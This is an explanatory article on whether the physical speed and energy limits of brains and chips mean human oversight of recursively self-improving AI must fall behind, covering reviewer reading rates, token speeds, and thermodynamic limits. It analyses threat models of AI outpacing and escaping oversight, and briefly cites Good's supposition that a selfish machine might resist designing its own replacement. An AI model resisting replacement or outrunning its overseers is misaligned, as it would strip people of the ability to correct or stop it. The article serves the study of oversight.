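# Physical limits on human oversight of recursively self-improving AI

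## The argument that human oversight must fall behind

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems develop successors that are better at developing AI. Human oversight means that people observe what a system does, judge it, and can change or stop it in time. Several writers on AI risk argue, starting from physics, that the improvement must outpace the oversight. Chips carry signals far faster than nerves do, so an AI could come to think much faster than the people watching it, and an AI that improves itself could widen the gap with every round. The conclusion also depends on many assumptions besides the speed of chips.

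In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962), a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby. People would educate it, teach it its own construction, and then ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. Three years later, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

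Good went on to call this machine the last invention that people need ever make. Many quotations stop there, including the one that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses. The full sentence, which Vernor Vinge gives in *Technological Singularity*, adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's hope for control therefore depended on the machine's help, and people still disagree about whether they could trust such help.

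### What the "self" is

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word "recursive" for a system that improves its own ability to make improvements. He contrasts this with running a program that optimises other programs for speed on its own code, which makes it faster but no better at finding improvements. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

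Recursive self-improvement can mean two different things. A program may rewrite the code it runs on, which Yampolskiy calls direct self-improvement. Or a company may use its current AI to write code, run experiments and train a new model, leaving the current one unchanged. Good had noticed the difference by 1962. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

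*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In a company, each stage leaves code, logs or figures that an overseer could read before the next stage begins, but a program that edits itself as it runs need not pause for this kind of review.

AI companies today mostly mean the second arrangement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the term to an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says "We are not there yet", although by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The broad sense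 suits questions of oversight better, because oversight could gradually disappear long before the last person leaves the process.

Neither usage makes clear what the "self" is. Yampolskiy observed that little of the original code would remain after enough rewrites, and suggested that the phrase might as well stand for recursive source-code improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, November 2026) returns to the question. It argues that recent gains are concentrated in work such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that each improvement loop replaces a person's judgement with an automatic signal. The loop then improves whatever the signal measures. Salvaggio compares many copies of one model with no fresh source of signals to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

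Even so, AI research can speed up a good deal with people still in the loop. The important part is the source of the signal, because the loop has to wait for people unless a program supplies the signal, in which case their job becomes checking the program.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues split oversight into understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. In practice it takes three forms. People can approve each action before it takes effect, as when an engineer reads every change that an AI proposes to its successor's training code. They can watch the work as it happens and step in when something looks wrong. Or they can set the goal at the start and review the result at the end, for instance by testing a finished model. Approval takes human time for every action. Watching takes less, but people have to respond quickly to problems. A review can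 take weeks, provided that nobody uses the result until it is finished and that somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.

How hard all this is depends on three quantities that the word "fast" runs together. Take a bakery:

- **Serial speed** is how fast a mind or machine completes steps that each depend on the one before. Dough has to rise before it bakes, so a loaf may take four hours however many bakers stand around it.
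- **Throughput** is how much work is done per unit of time, counting all parallel copies. Ten more ovens multiply the loaves per hour and leave the four hours as they were.
- **Latency** is the delay between an event and the response to it, here the time from someone's tipping in too much salt to the baker's correcting the dough.

If a bakery makes 200 loaves an hour and takes three hours to correct an oversalted dough, it will make 600 salty loaves. The number of errors is proportional to throughput multiplied by latency, so making loaves ten times as fast does as much damage as taking ten times as long to correct the mistake.

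Computer scientists separate serial speed from throughput by comparing the total work in a task with its longest chain of dependent steps, which extra processors cannot shorten. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the example of adding up a list of numbers. One processor has to go through the whole list. With as many processors as numbers, the numbers can be added in pairs simultaneously, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 numbers take ten rounds. Calculating the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity cannot be split up this way, because each position depends on the one before.

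In a remark included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good estimated that computers' pulse speed was perhaps a million times the brain's, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel".

AI systems' advantages in numbers and speed strain oversight in different ways. A thousand AI copies working at human speed would produce more than one reviewer could check, but a thousand reviewers could in principle keep up. If a single train of thought ran a thousand times faster than anyone reads, adding reviewers would not let them follow it in real time. They could still divide up the transcript afterwards, if the system left a faithful one and waited while they read it.

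The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets. Chan and colleagues, who set out the idea for AI research, distinguish the oversight a company could carry out from what it does carry out, since a company may have the staff and tools but skip the work to save money or time. Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments to review, their results may be harder to understand, and the remaining staff may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. But automation also frees people's time for oversight, AI systems leave fuller records than human workers do, and software can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. Speed explains only some of these effects, and a company that halves its review staff widens the gap even if its hardware stays the same.

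### The argument in six premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument from hardware in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A passage from the book, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, lists ten advantages of digital minds, including components about ten million times faster than neurons and the ease of copying software onto any available hardware. Bostrom also asks how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, summarises his answer as decades or centuries in a slow take-off, months or years in a moderate one, and as little as minutes in a fast one.

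Those durations matter for oversight because they determine what people have time to do. As Sandberg explains Bostrom's scheme, society can respond to a slow take-off with considered action, while a fast one is over before human decisions matter. In a take-off of intermediate speed, people would rely heavily on plans made beforehand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make a similar argument. In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they allow a thousand sequential transistor operations for each nerve impulse and still find that digital minds on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than people. They add that the physical limits are far higher. Their figure illustrates what is possible and doesn't forecast the speed of any real system.

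In a 2015 paper, Yampolskiy lists much the same advantages but is more cautious about where they lead. He accepts that computation has ultimate physical limits, says that recursively self-improving software has not been proven possible, and leaves open whether anyone could pause self-improvement at a chosen point. He has since argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

None of these passages sets out every step between fast hardware and failing oversight. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

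1. Speed premise: AI can think much faster, or in much greater volume, than people.
2. Headroom premise: physics and engineering leave room for that advantage to keep growing.
3. Loop premise: no slow step, such as experiments, chips or power, holds self-improvement to a human pace.
4. Tracking premise: adequate oversight requires people to keep up with the system's own rate of work.
5. Delegation premise: tools and other AIs cannot carry the load of oversight without needing as much oversight themselves.
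6. Pacing premise: people cannot, or will not, make the system wait for them.

Conclusion: as AI improves itself, adequate human oversight becomes less and less feasible.

The Speed and Headroom premises are about physics and engineering. The Loop premise is partly physical, because experiments and chip factories take time, and partly economic, because money buys more experiments and factories. The Tracking and Delegation premises are about checking, specifically how much of a piece of work someone has to follow to judge it, and whether a helper can follow it for them. The Pacing premise is about institutions and the pressures on them.

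The conclusion does not follow from the Speed premise alone, as airbags show. Sandberg notes that within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, the control unit decides whether to fire the airbag. No person could approve the decision in that time. Engineers oversee airbags by testing the design before sale and investigating failures afterwards, so the Tracking premise does not hold for airbags.

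Proponents can reply that the airbag in a car has the design that engineers tested, whereas a self-improving system keeps replacing what they tested. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on how often the replacements come and whether each one waits for a new test, which are matters for the Loop and Pacing premises.

The obvious remedy is to have a machine do the fast part of oversight. Stock exchanges do this with circuit-breakers, rules that halt trading automatically. Sandberg worries that these rules stop the events their designers described in advance but may let through anything else. The Delegation premise extends this worry to every tool and every AI overseer. This claim is much stronger than the example supports, because circuit-breakers are crude and an AI overseer might not be.

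Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If the company accepts the delay, it loses speed but keeps its oversight, which falls behind only if the company starts reviewing less. It might do so because, as Sandberg argues, teams racing each other have an incentive to skimp on safety work that slows them down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, however, lists speed limits on capability growth and enforced pauses among the restrictions that the dangers might justify. Whether anyone would adopt them depends on politics rather than on the physical limits of neurons or transistors.

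### Three different conclusions

"Oversight will fail" can mean three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

The claim that human oversight must fall behind can mean that nobody can read and approve each action as the system takes it. The Speed premise nearly establishes this for any system that people leave to run at its own pace. This alone may be harmless, as it is with airbags, which deploy without anyone's approval.

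Falling behind can also mean that oversight of outcomes fails, so that people look at the finished successor and cannot tell whether it does what they wanted. A machine's speed gives little reason to expect this failure. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, reports Bostrom's distinction between an intelligence that does what people do, only faster, and one that can do intellectual tasks people cannot, but is not necessarily faster at anything. Reviewers could be completely unable to judge a machine of the second kind, even a slow one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected such machines to design all later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Yampolskiy notes that a proof that a program is safe holds only for the code it describes, so each rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspects that re-proving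 slightly altered code is easier than starting afresh.

Finally, it can mean that people lose the power to stop the system. Whether they can stop it depends on latency relative to the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. In Sandberg's example, a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just enough for a telephone call, and about 5 between Islamabad and Delhi. People who can neither follow a system's steps nor judge its results may still be able to switch it off, if the switch works and they are willing to use it in time. Conversely, a crew may understand its missile perfectly but be unable to call it back.

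Different kinds of evidence bear on the six premises. Measurements of nerves and chips and calculations of energy limits bear on the Speed and Headroom premises, and mathematical models of growth bear on the Loop premise. The evidence on the Tracking premise comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, and from experiments on people who supervise fast machines. The evidence on the Delegation premise comes from the mathematics of checking and from tests of scalable oversight, methods meant to let weaker or slower judges supervise more capable systems. The evidence on the Pacing premise comes from AI developers' reports about their own reviews and from the results of past attempts to make fast systems wait.

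## Signal speed and speed of thought in brains and chips

People who argue for the Speed premise usually start by comparing the components of brains and computers. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Signals in metal wire travel at more than half the speed of light in a vacuum, or over 150,000 kilometres a second, and light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed. At these speeds, a nerve signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain. A signal in a wire takes about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), making it about 1.5 million times faster.

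Neurons also fire slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average rate in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few spikes (electrical pulses) a second. The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain average about 50 a second when strongly stimulated. A computer chip's clock ticks a billion times a second (1 gigahertz) or more. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz.

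### The 10,000-fold estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares get their figure of 10,000 from these rates with two divisions. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second and a fast neuron fires about 100 times, so the transistor is ahead by

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000,

which is also the figure in Bostrom's list. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations for each neural spike, which leaves

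10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000.

Most of the argument about this estimate concerns the figure of 1,000 sequential transistor switches per spike. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors that together hold the state of one neuron. These transistors have to change state 1,000 times in a row for every spike, because the strength of the pulse varies along its route and each reading of it affects the next. They consider this figure generous. It covers only passing a spike along, not the neuron's "decision" whether to fire. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that decision would take, but would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over 1,000 switches.

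The estimate depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, because transistors can do the rest of the work in parallel. Some critics object that a single spike may be worth millions or billions of transistor operations, which may be true of the total work but doesn't determine the length of that chain. A textbook neuron weighs about 1,000 inputs and adds them up. A circuit could weigh all the inputs at once, then add the results in ten rounds, as in Sandberg's example. A chip needs around eight clock cycles to multiply two numbers, so if every round takes that long, one round of weighing and ten of adding take 11 × 8 = 88 cycles. Real neurons are more complicated than this, but 88 is well below 1,000.

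The figure of 100 spikes a second is also questionable. Zheng and Meister report that a single optic nerve fibre can time its signals to within a millisecond. If the brain's basic step is one millisecond rather than 10, the chip's advantage falls from 10,000 to 1,000, which is still very large.

A more serious problem is that nobody has built such a circuit or knows how it should be wired. This does not refute an estimate of what is possible, but AI companies rent or buy whole chips, whose transistors spend much of their time idle until data arrives.

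### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil's short post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is about this waiting. It was written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip. Erdil accepts that the H100's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but argues that the chip does nothing useful in one tick.

The argument needs a little background. A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and the main work in each layer is matrix multiplication, which combines one large table of numbers with another. Erdil's calculation for the A100 runs as follows:

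1. Fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and from the next-nearest 200 to 350.
2. These delays and others add up, so the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication at all. That is more than 6,000 clock cycles.
3. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes at least 100 microseconds.
4. A typical large model has about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each that have to happen one after the other. This makes 200 in series.
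5. 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but it cannot give any one of them a second token sooner, because each token depends on all those before it. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires twice in that time, so the transistor's ten-million-fold speed advantage has almost disappeared by the time the chip produces one token.

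Erdil also argues that AI models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, and a leading model needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> for each token, so a brain has the capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This part of the argument is weaker because capacity is a poor guide to how fast anyone thinks. A person who types quickly manages only two words a second.

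The figure of 50 tokens a second also depends on how the operator chooses to run the model. If each multiplication took the 4.5-microsecond minimum from step 2 instead of the 100 microseconds from step 3, the 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. The operator would have to split the model across many chips, leave most of each chip idle, and find a way to avoid delays in the links between them. The obstacle is largely cost, which would make this a bad business decision in most cases.

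### Replies to Erdil

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that the comparison was unfair to silicon. The brain has separate physical machinery for every connection, while an AI chip reuses a limited number of multiplying circuits. The engineer imagined a machine with one circuit for each of the 175 billion connections in a model the size of GPT-3. The machine would need about 310,000 times as many circuits as an H100 has. It would run one to two million times faster than a brain, if the brain's parts work at 1 to 2 kilohertz.

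Erdil replied that the speed of light limits how fast such a chip could run. A flat chip on the scale of the brain, with 10<sup>15</sup> multiplying circuits, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a clock that kept the whole chip in step could tick only about 300,000 times a second. That is a few hundred times the brain's rate, far short of a million times. The engineer replied that nobody would build it that way, and that thousands of separate chips, each with its own clock, could pass results along by optical fibre. Erdil pointed out that a signal would still have to travel through the chips before work on the next token could begin.

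They didn't settle the exact figure, but even Erdil's rough limit for this clumsy design allows a large speed-up. The engineer also conceded that there was little reason to build the machine, because the same chips earn more when many users share them at a slower speed.

Another reply compares power density, the power used per unit of volume, instead of clock speed. On one rough estimate, chips have about 10,000 times the power density of brains, which suggests that they could run a brain's methods much faster than the brain does. One critic who had called the transistor argument invalid withdrew the objection after reading this. Others still think that a thousand operations per spike is far too few. The two figures of 10,000 agree partly by luck, since Yudkowsky and Soares chose a thousand operations per spike as an illustration. Power density also doesn't measure how many steps a thought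 takes.

### How fast models write in late 2026

Speeds measured since Erdil's calculation support some of what each side said. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which tests and compares AI models, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 tokens a second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67. These were among the most capable models on the list, each at its highest listed setting. None reached twice Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, despite several years of better chips.

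Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the price per token. Dion Harris of Nvidia reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) that, on the company's ordinary AI chips, this version of the model generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard one.

Specialised chips can run models even faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol running at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most capable model when the company announced this in August, so customers did not have to accept a weaker model to get this speed. The fastest model on Artificial Analysis' list, Celeris-1, reached 1,581 tokens a second but had no intelligence score on the list.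 The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, reached 428 tokens a second and scored 14, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Erdil was right about the chips of the time, and right that nobody can infer speed of thought from clock rate. The engineer was right that different hardware would be much faster, but 14 times faster is far less than 10,000 or a million times.

Tokens per second are also an imperfect measure of thinking. Current models reason at length in writing before they answer, and the user can choose how much reasoning they do. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task in the company's main test at its highest reasoning setting, and 3.1 minutes at its lowest. The extra time raises its score from 43 to 57. A faster chip might therefore give the user the same answer sooner, or a better answer after the same wait.

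A model's lead over people also depends heavily on the task. Erdil estimated that a language model of the time wrote about 20 times as fast as a quick typist, while computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. On some tasks, machines first matched people by being slower. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong at chess as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but a chess program on an ordinary computer could match him only with far more thinking time than he had.

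### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tried to express the speed of human behaviour as a single number. Their unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

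Typing shows how this works. An expert types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

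Typists do seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

People are slow even at taking in information, so their fingers are not the main obstacle. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so a competitor who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

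Ten bits a second is a rounded figure, and some of the results Zheng and Meister collected are well above it. They list speech at 39 bits a second and object recognition at 30 to 50. For reading, which matters most for an overseer, they give 28 to 45 bits a second, based on research into eye movements. At one bit a letter and five letters a word, that is about 340 to 540 words a minute.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, made a broader criticism in The New York Times (2024), that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Zheng and Meister's discussion of unconscious processing does not deal with balance or walking. They answer a different objection, that the brain stores far more of what it sees than people can report. In one experiment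 they cite, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. But the kittens had learned only that lines come in a 40-degree range of angles instead of 180 degrees, which is about two bits of information.

The point hardly matters for oversight, because reading a report and deciding whether to approve it are conscious tasks. Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for such tasks.

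People also do this kind of work one piece at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that a guest at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A reviewer who opens a second transcript on another screen will read both more slowly. Zheng and Meister also expect little benefit from connecting brains directly to computers, which Elon Musk has proposed as a way for people to keep up with AI. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that he could communicate just as well by telephone.

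### A day's writing and the time to read it

These figures make it possible to estimate how long one person would need to read what an AI system writes in a day. Suppose that a single copy writes without a break at 50 tokens a second, which is near the bottom of the range for GPT-6 Astra. In 24 hours it produces

50 × 86,400 seconds = 4.32 million tokens.

Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, so this is nearly 6,500 pages, or 3.24 million words at 500 words a page. A person reading 340 words a minute would need 159 hours to read them, or almost 20 eight-hour working days. At 540 words a minute, it would still take 100 hours.

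The table varies the AI's speed and the number of copies separately. It assumes the slower reading speed, and its first row describes an imaginary AI that writes no faster than an expert typist.

| Writing speed of each copy | Words in 24 hours, one copy | Hours to read, one copy | Hours to read, 1,000 copies | Readers for 1,000 copies, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words a minute | 173,000 | 8.5 | 8,500 | 1,060 |
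| 50 tokens a second | 3.24 million | 159 | 159,000 | 19,900 |
| 750 tokens a second | 48.6 million | 2,380 | 2.38 million | 298,000 |

The AI in the first row writes about a third as fast as a person reads, so one reader could follow two copies in real time with about 18 minutes to spare every hour. With 1,000 copies running at the same speed, the company needs more than a thousand full-time readers. Moving one copy from the ordinary speed of 50 tokens a second to the specialised chip's 750 multiplies the reading by 15, while running 1,000 copies at the ordinary speed multiplies it by 1,000.

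These numbers are rough, and they probably overstate how much a working AI writes. An AI that runs experiments spends part of the day waiting for results, and if it waits half the time, there is half as much to read. But the reading speed is for ordinary English, and few people can check computer code or a mathematical proof at 340 words a minute. After reading the work, a reviewer still has to decide whether it is any good. Overseeing a system doesn't require reading every word, just as a manager doesn't read every email the staff send. The Tracking premise is about how much an overseer can safely skip.

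The Speed premise is true in its serial form, but by a much smaller margin than comparing neurons with transistors suggests. At their standard speeds, the leading models write about 6 to 12 times as fast as people read, and GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised chips writes 60 to 100 times as fast. The premise is much stronger in its volume form, which needs no assumptions about how neurons work, because anyone who can pay for more chips can run more copies while a person's reading speed stays the same. A 10,000-fold advantage in serial speed remains a claim about circuits that nobody has built. The Headroom premise covers whether anyone could build and power them.

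## Energy and hardware limits on how far the gap can widen

People probably can't keep improving, so how much further the gap between people and machines widens depends on how much machines improve. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons, the fibres that carry nerve signals, may already be at or close to their physical limit. Machines have limits too, most obviously in the electricity they use.

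### A brain and a chip

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*), while Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts. To compare them fairly, we need to know how much computing each does with a joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the H100 at about 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one arithmetic step on a pair of numbers. Dividing by the chip's 700 watts gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule.

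The brain is much harder to measure, because it doesn't do arithmetic in countable steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computing would be enough to do everything a brain can do. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

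Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross them every second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Uncertainty about synapse counts and firing rates accounts for a factor of 100 in that range, and uncertainty about how much detail matters accounts for another factor of 100.

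Other methods widen the range of estimates. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes attempts to estimate the whole brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which leads to an estimate of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for the brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's signals leads to 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, but the networks may use more computation than its work requires.

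All of these are estimates of what would be enough, and the true minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that that many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not whether fewer would do.

The comparison with the H100 depends heavily on which estimate is right:

| Computing needed to match a brain | Brain's operations per joule, at 20 W | Brain's efficiency compared with an H100 |
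|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about a third |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | about 35 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 3,500 times |

The brain is probably ahead, then. Chiel and colleagues cite a much more extreme estimate, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That estimate starts from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate a mouse brain's circuits in realistic biological detail. But an AI doesn't need to imitate the brain's cells to do the same tasks as a person.

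Chips are less energy-efficient than the brain, which reduces how many AIs a company can run but does not stop it from running a few of them much faster than a brain. Suppose a company has 100 megawatts for its chips, enough for about 143,000 H100s. On Carlsmith's central estimate, each chip does as much arithmetic as one brain, so the company could run about 143,000 AIs at the brain's pace. If its software could spread each AI's work over 1,000 chips, it could instead run 143 AIs at a thousand times that pace. With the brain's efficiency, the same power would run five million AIs at the brain's pace.

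Electricity was also a small part of the cost when Ho and colleagues wrote. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and the electricity to run one for five years cost about $3,000.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. Seth Lloyd explains the reason in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, but at the level of atoms the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one. The information about the bit's earlier value must therefore remain somewhere. If the computer doesn't keep it, it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat.

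The size of the cost follows from the definition of entropy, which is *k* ln *W* for a system with *W* possible states, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit takes it from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature *T* this takes *kT* ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about 27°C, that is

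1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

A device that used 20 watts at this limit could erase

20 ÷ (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) = 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

An arithmetic operation takes in two numbers and gives back one, so it normally loses information. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume about 10 bit erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 20 watts would power 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or 700,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a factor of a million from the limits of thermodynamics.

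Landauer's limit applies only when information is lost. Flipping a bit loses none, since flipping it again restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps like this one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratory, describes them as a route to very high energy efficiency, but ordinary chips don't work this way.

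### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell thinks that Landauer's formula makes the brain look much more wasteful than it is. In Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, the argument has three parts:

- **Reliability.** Heat would flip a bit stored with barely the minimum energy about half the time. Reliable storage takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum.
- **Analogue arithmetic.** A synapse does something like a multiplication, using the size of a signal instead of binary digits. To match 8-bit precision, it needs about 100,000 charged particles, each of which costs energy.
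- **Wiring.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and charges the cost of a bit for each tile that a signal crosses. That makes 10 to 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−15</sup> joules) for each bit and millimetre, which matches what real chips use.

Cannell concludes that the brain performs within about a factor of ten of the best possible machine of its size. If so, an AI as capable as a person would already have used up most of the possible improvement in hardware, leaving little for a sudden take-off.

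Cannell also attributes the brain's slowness to limits on power and heat. A brain-like machine that ran at a thousand steps a second on 10 watts would need 10 kilowatts to run at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts to run at a billion. If it were the size of a brain, the 10-megawatt machine would be hotter than the surface of the sun. But Cannell estimates that the 10-kilowatt machine would give off heat about as densely as a current graphics chip, so this argument leaves room for an artificial brain a thousand times as fast as a person's.

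*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, responds to the thermodynamic part of Cannell's argument. Storing a bit reliably may take 1 electronvolt, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and has to lose only *kT* ln 2. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue estimate. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

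The wiring argument attracted the most detailed criticism. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the results of a small contest to check Cannell's claims, Steven Byrnes rejects the idea that a signal is copied from tile to tile. When the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so there are no separate bits to copy and erase.

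Another winner, spxtr, gave a counterexample. A particular coaxial cable 100 metres long, fed with 1 watt, loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is too thick to fit inside a chip, but it shows that the energy use of real chip wiring comes from engineering rather than thermodynamics. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

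Some physicists had doubted the brain's efficiency before this debate. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records Riedel's opinion that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron needs to pass a single bit along its axon.

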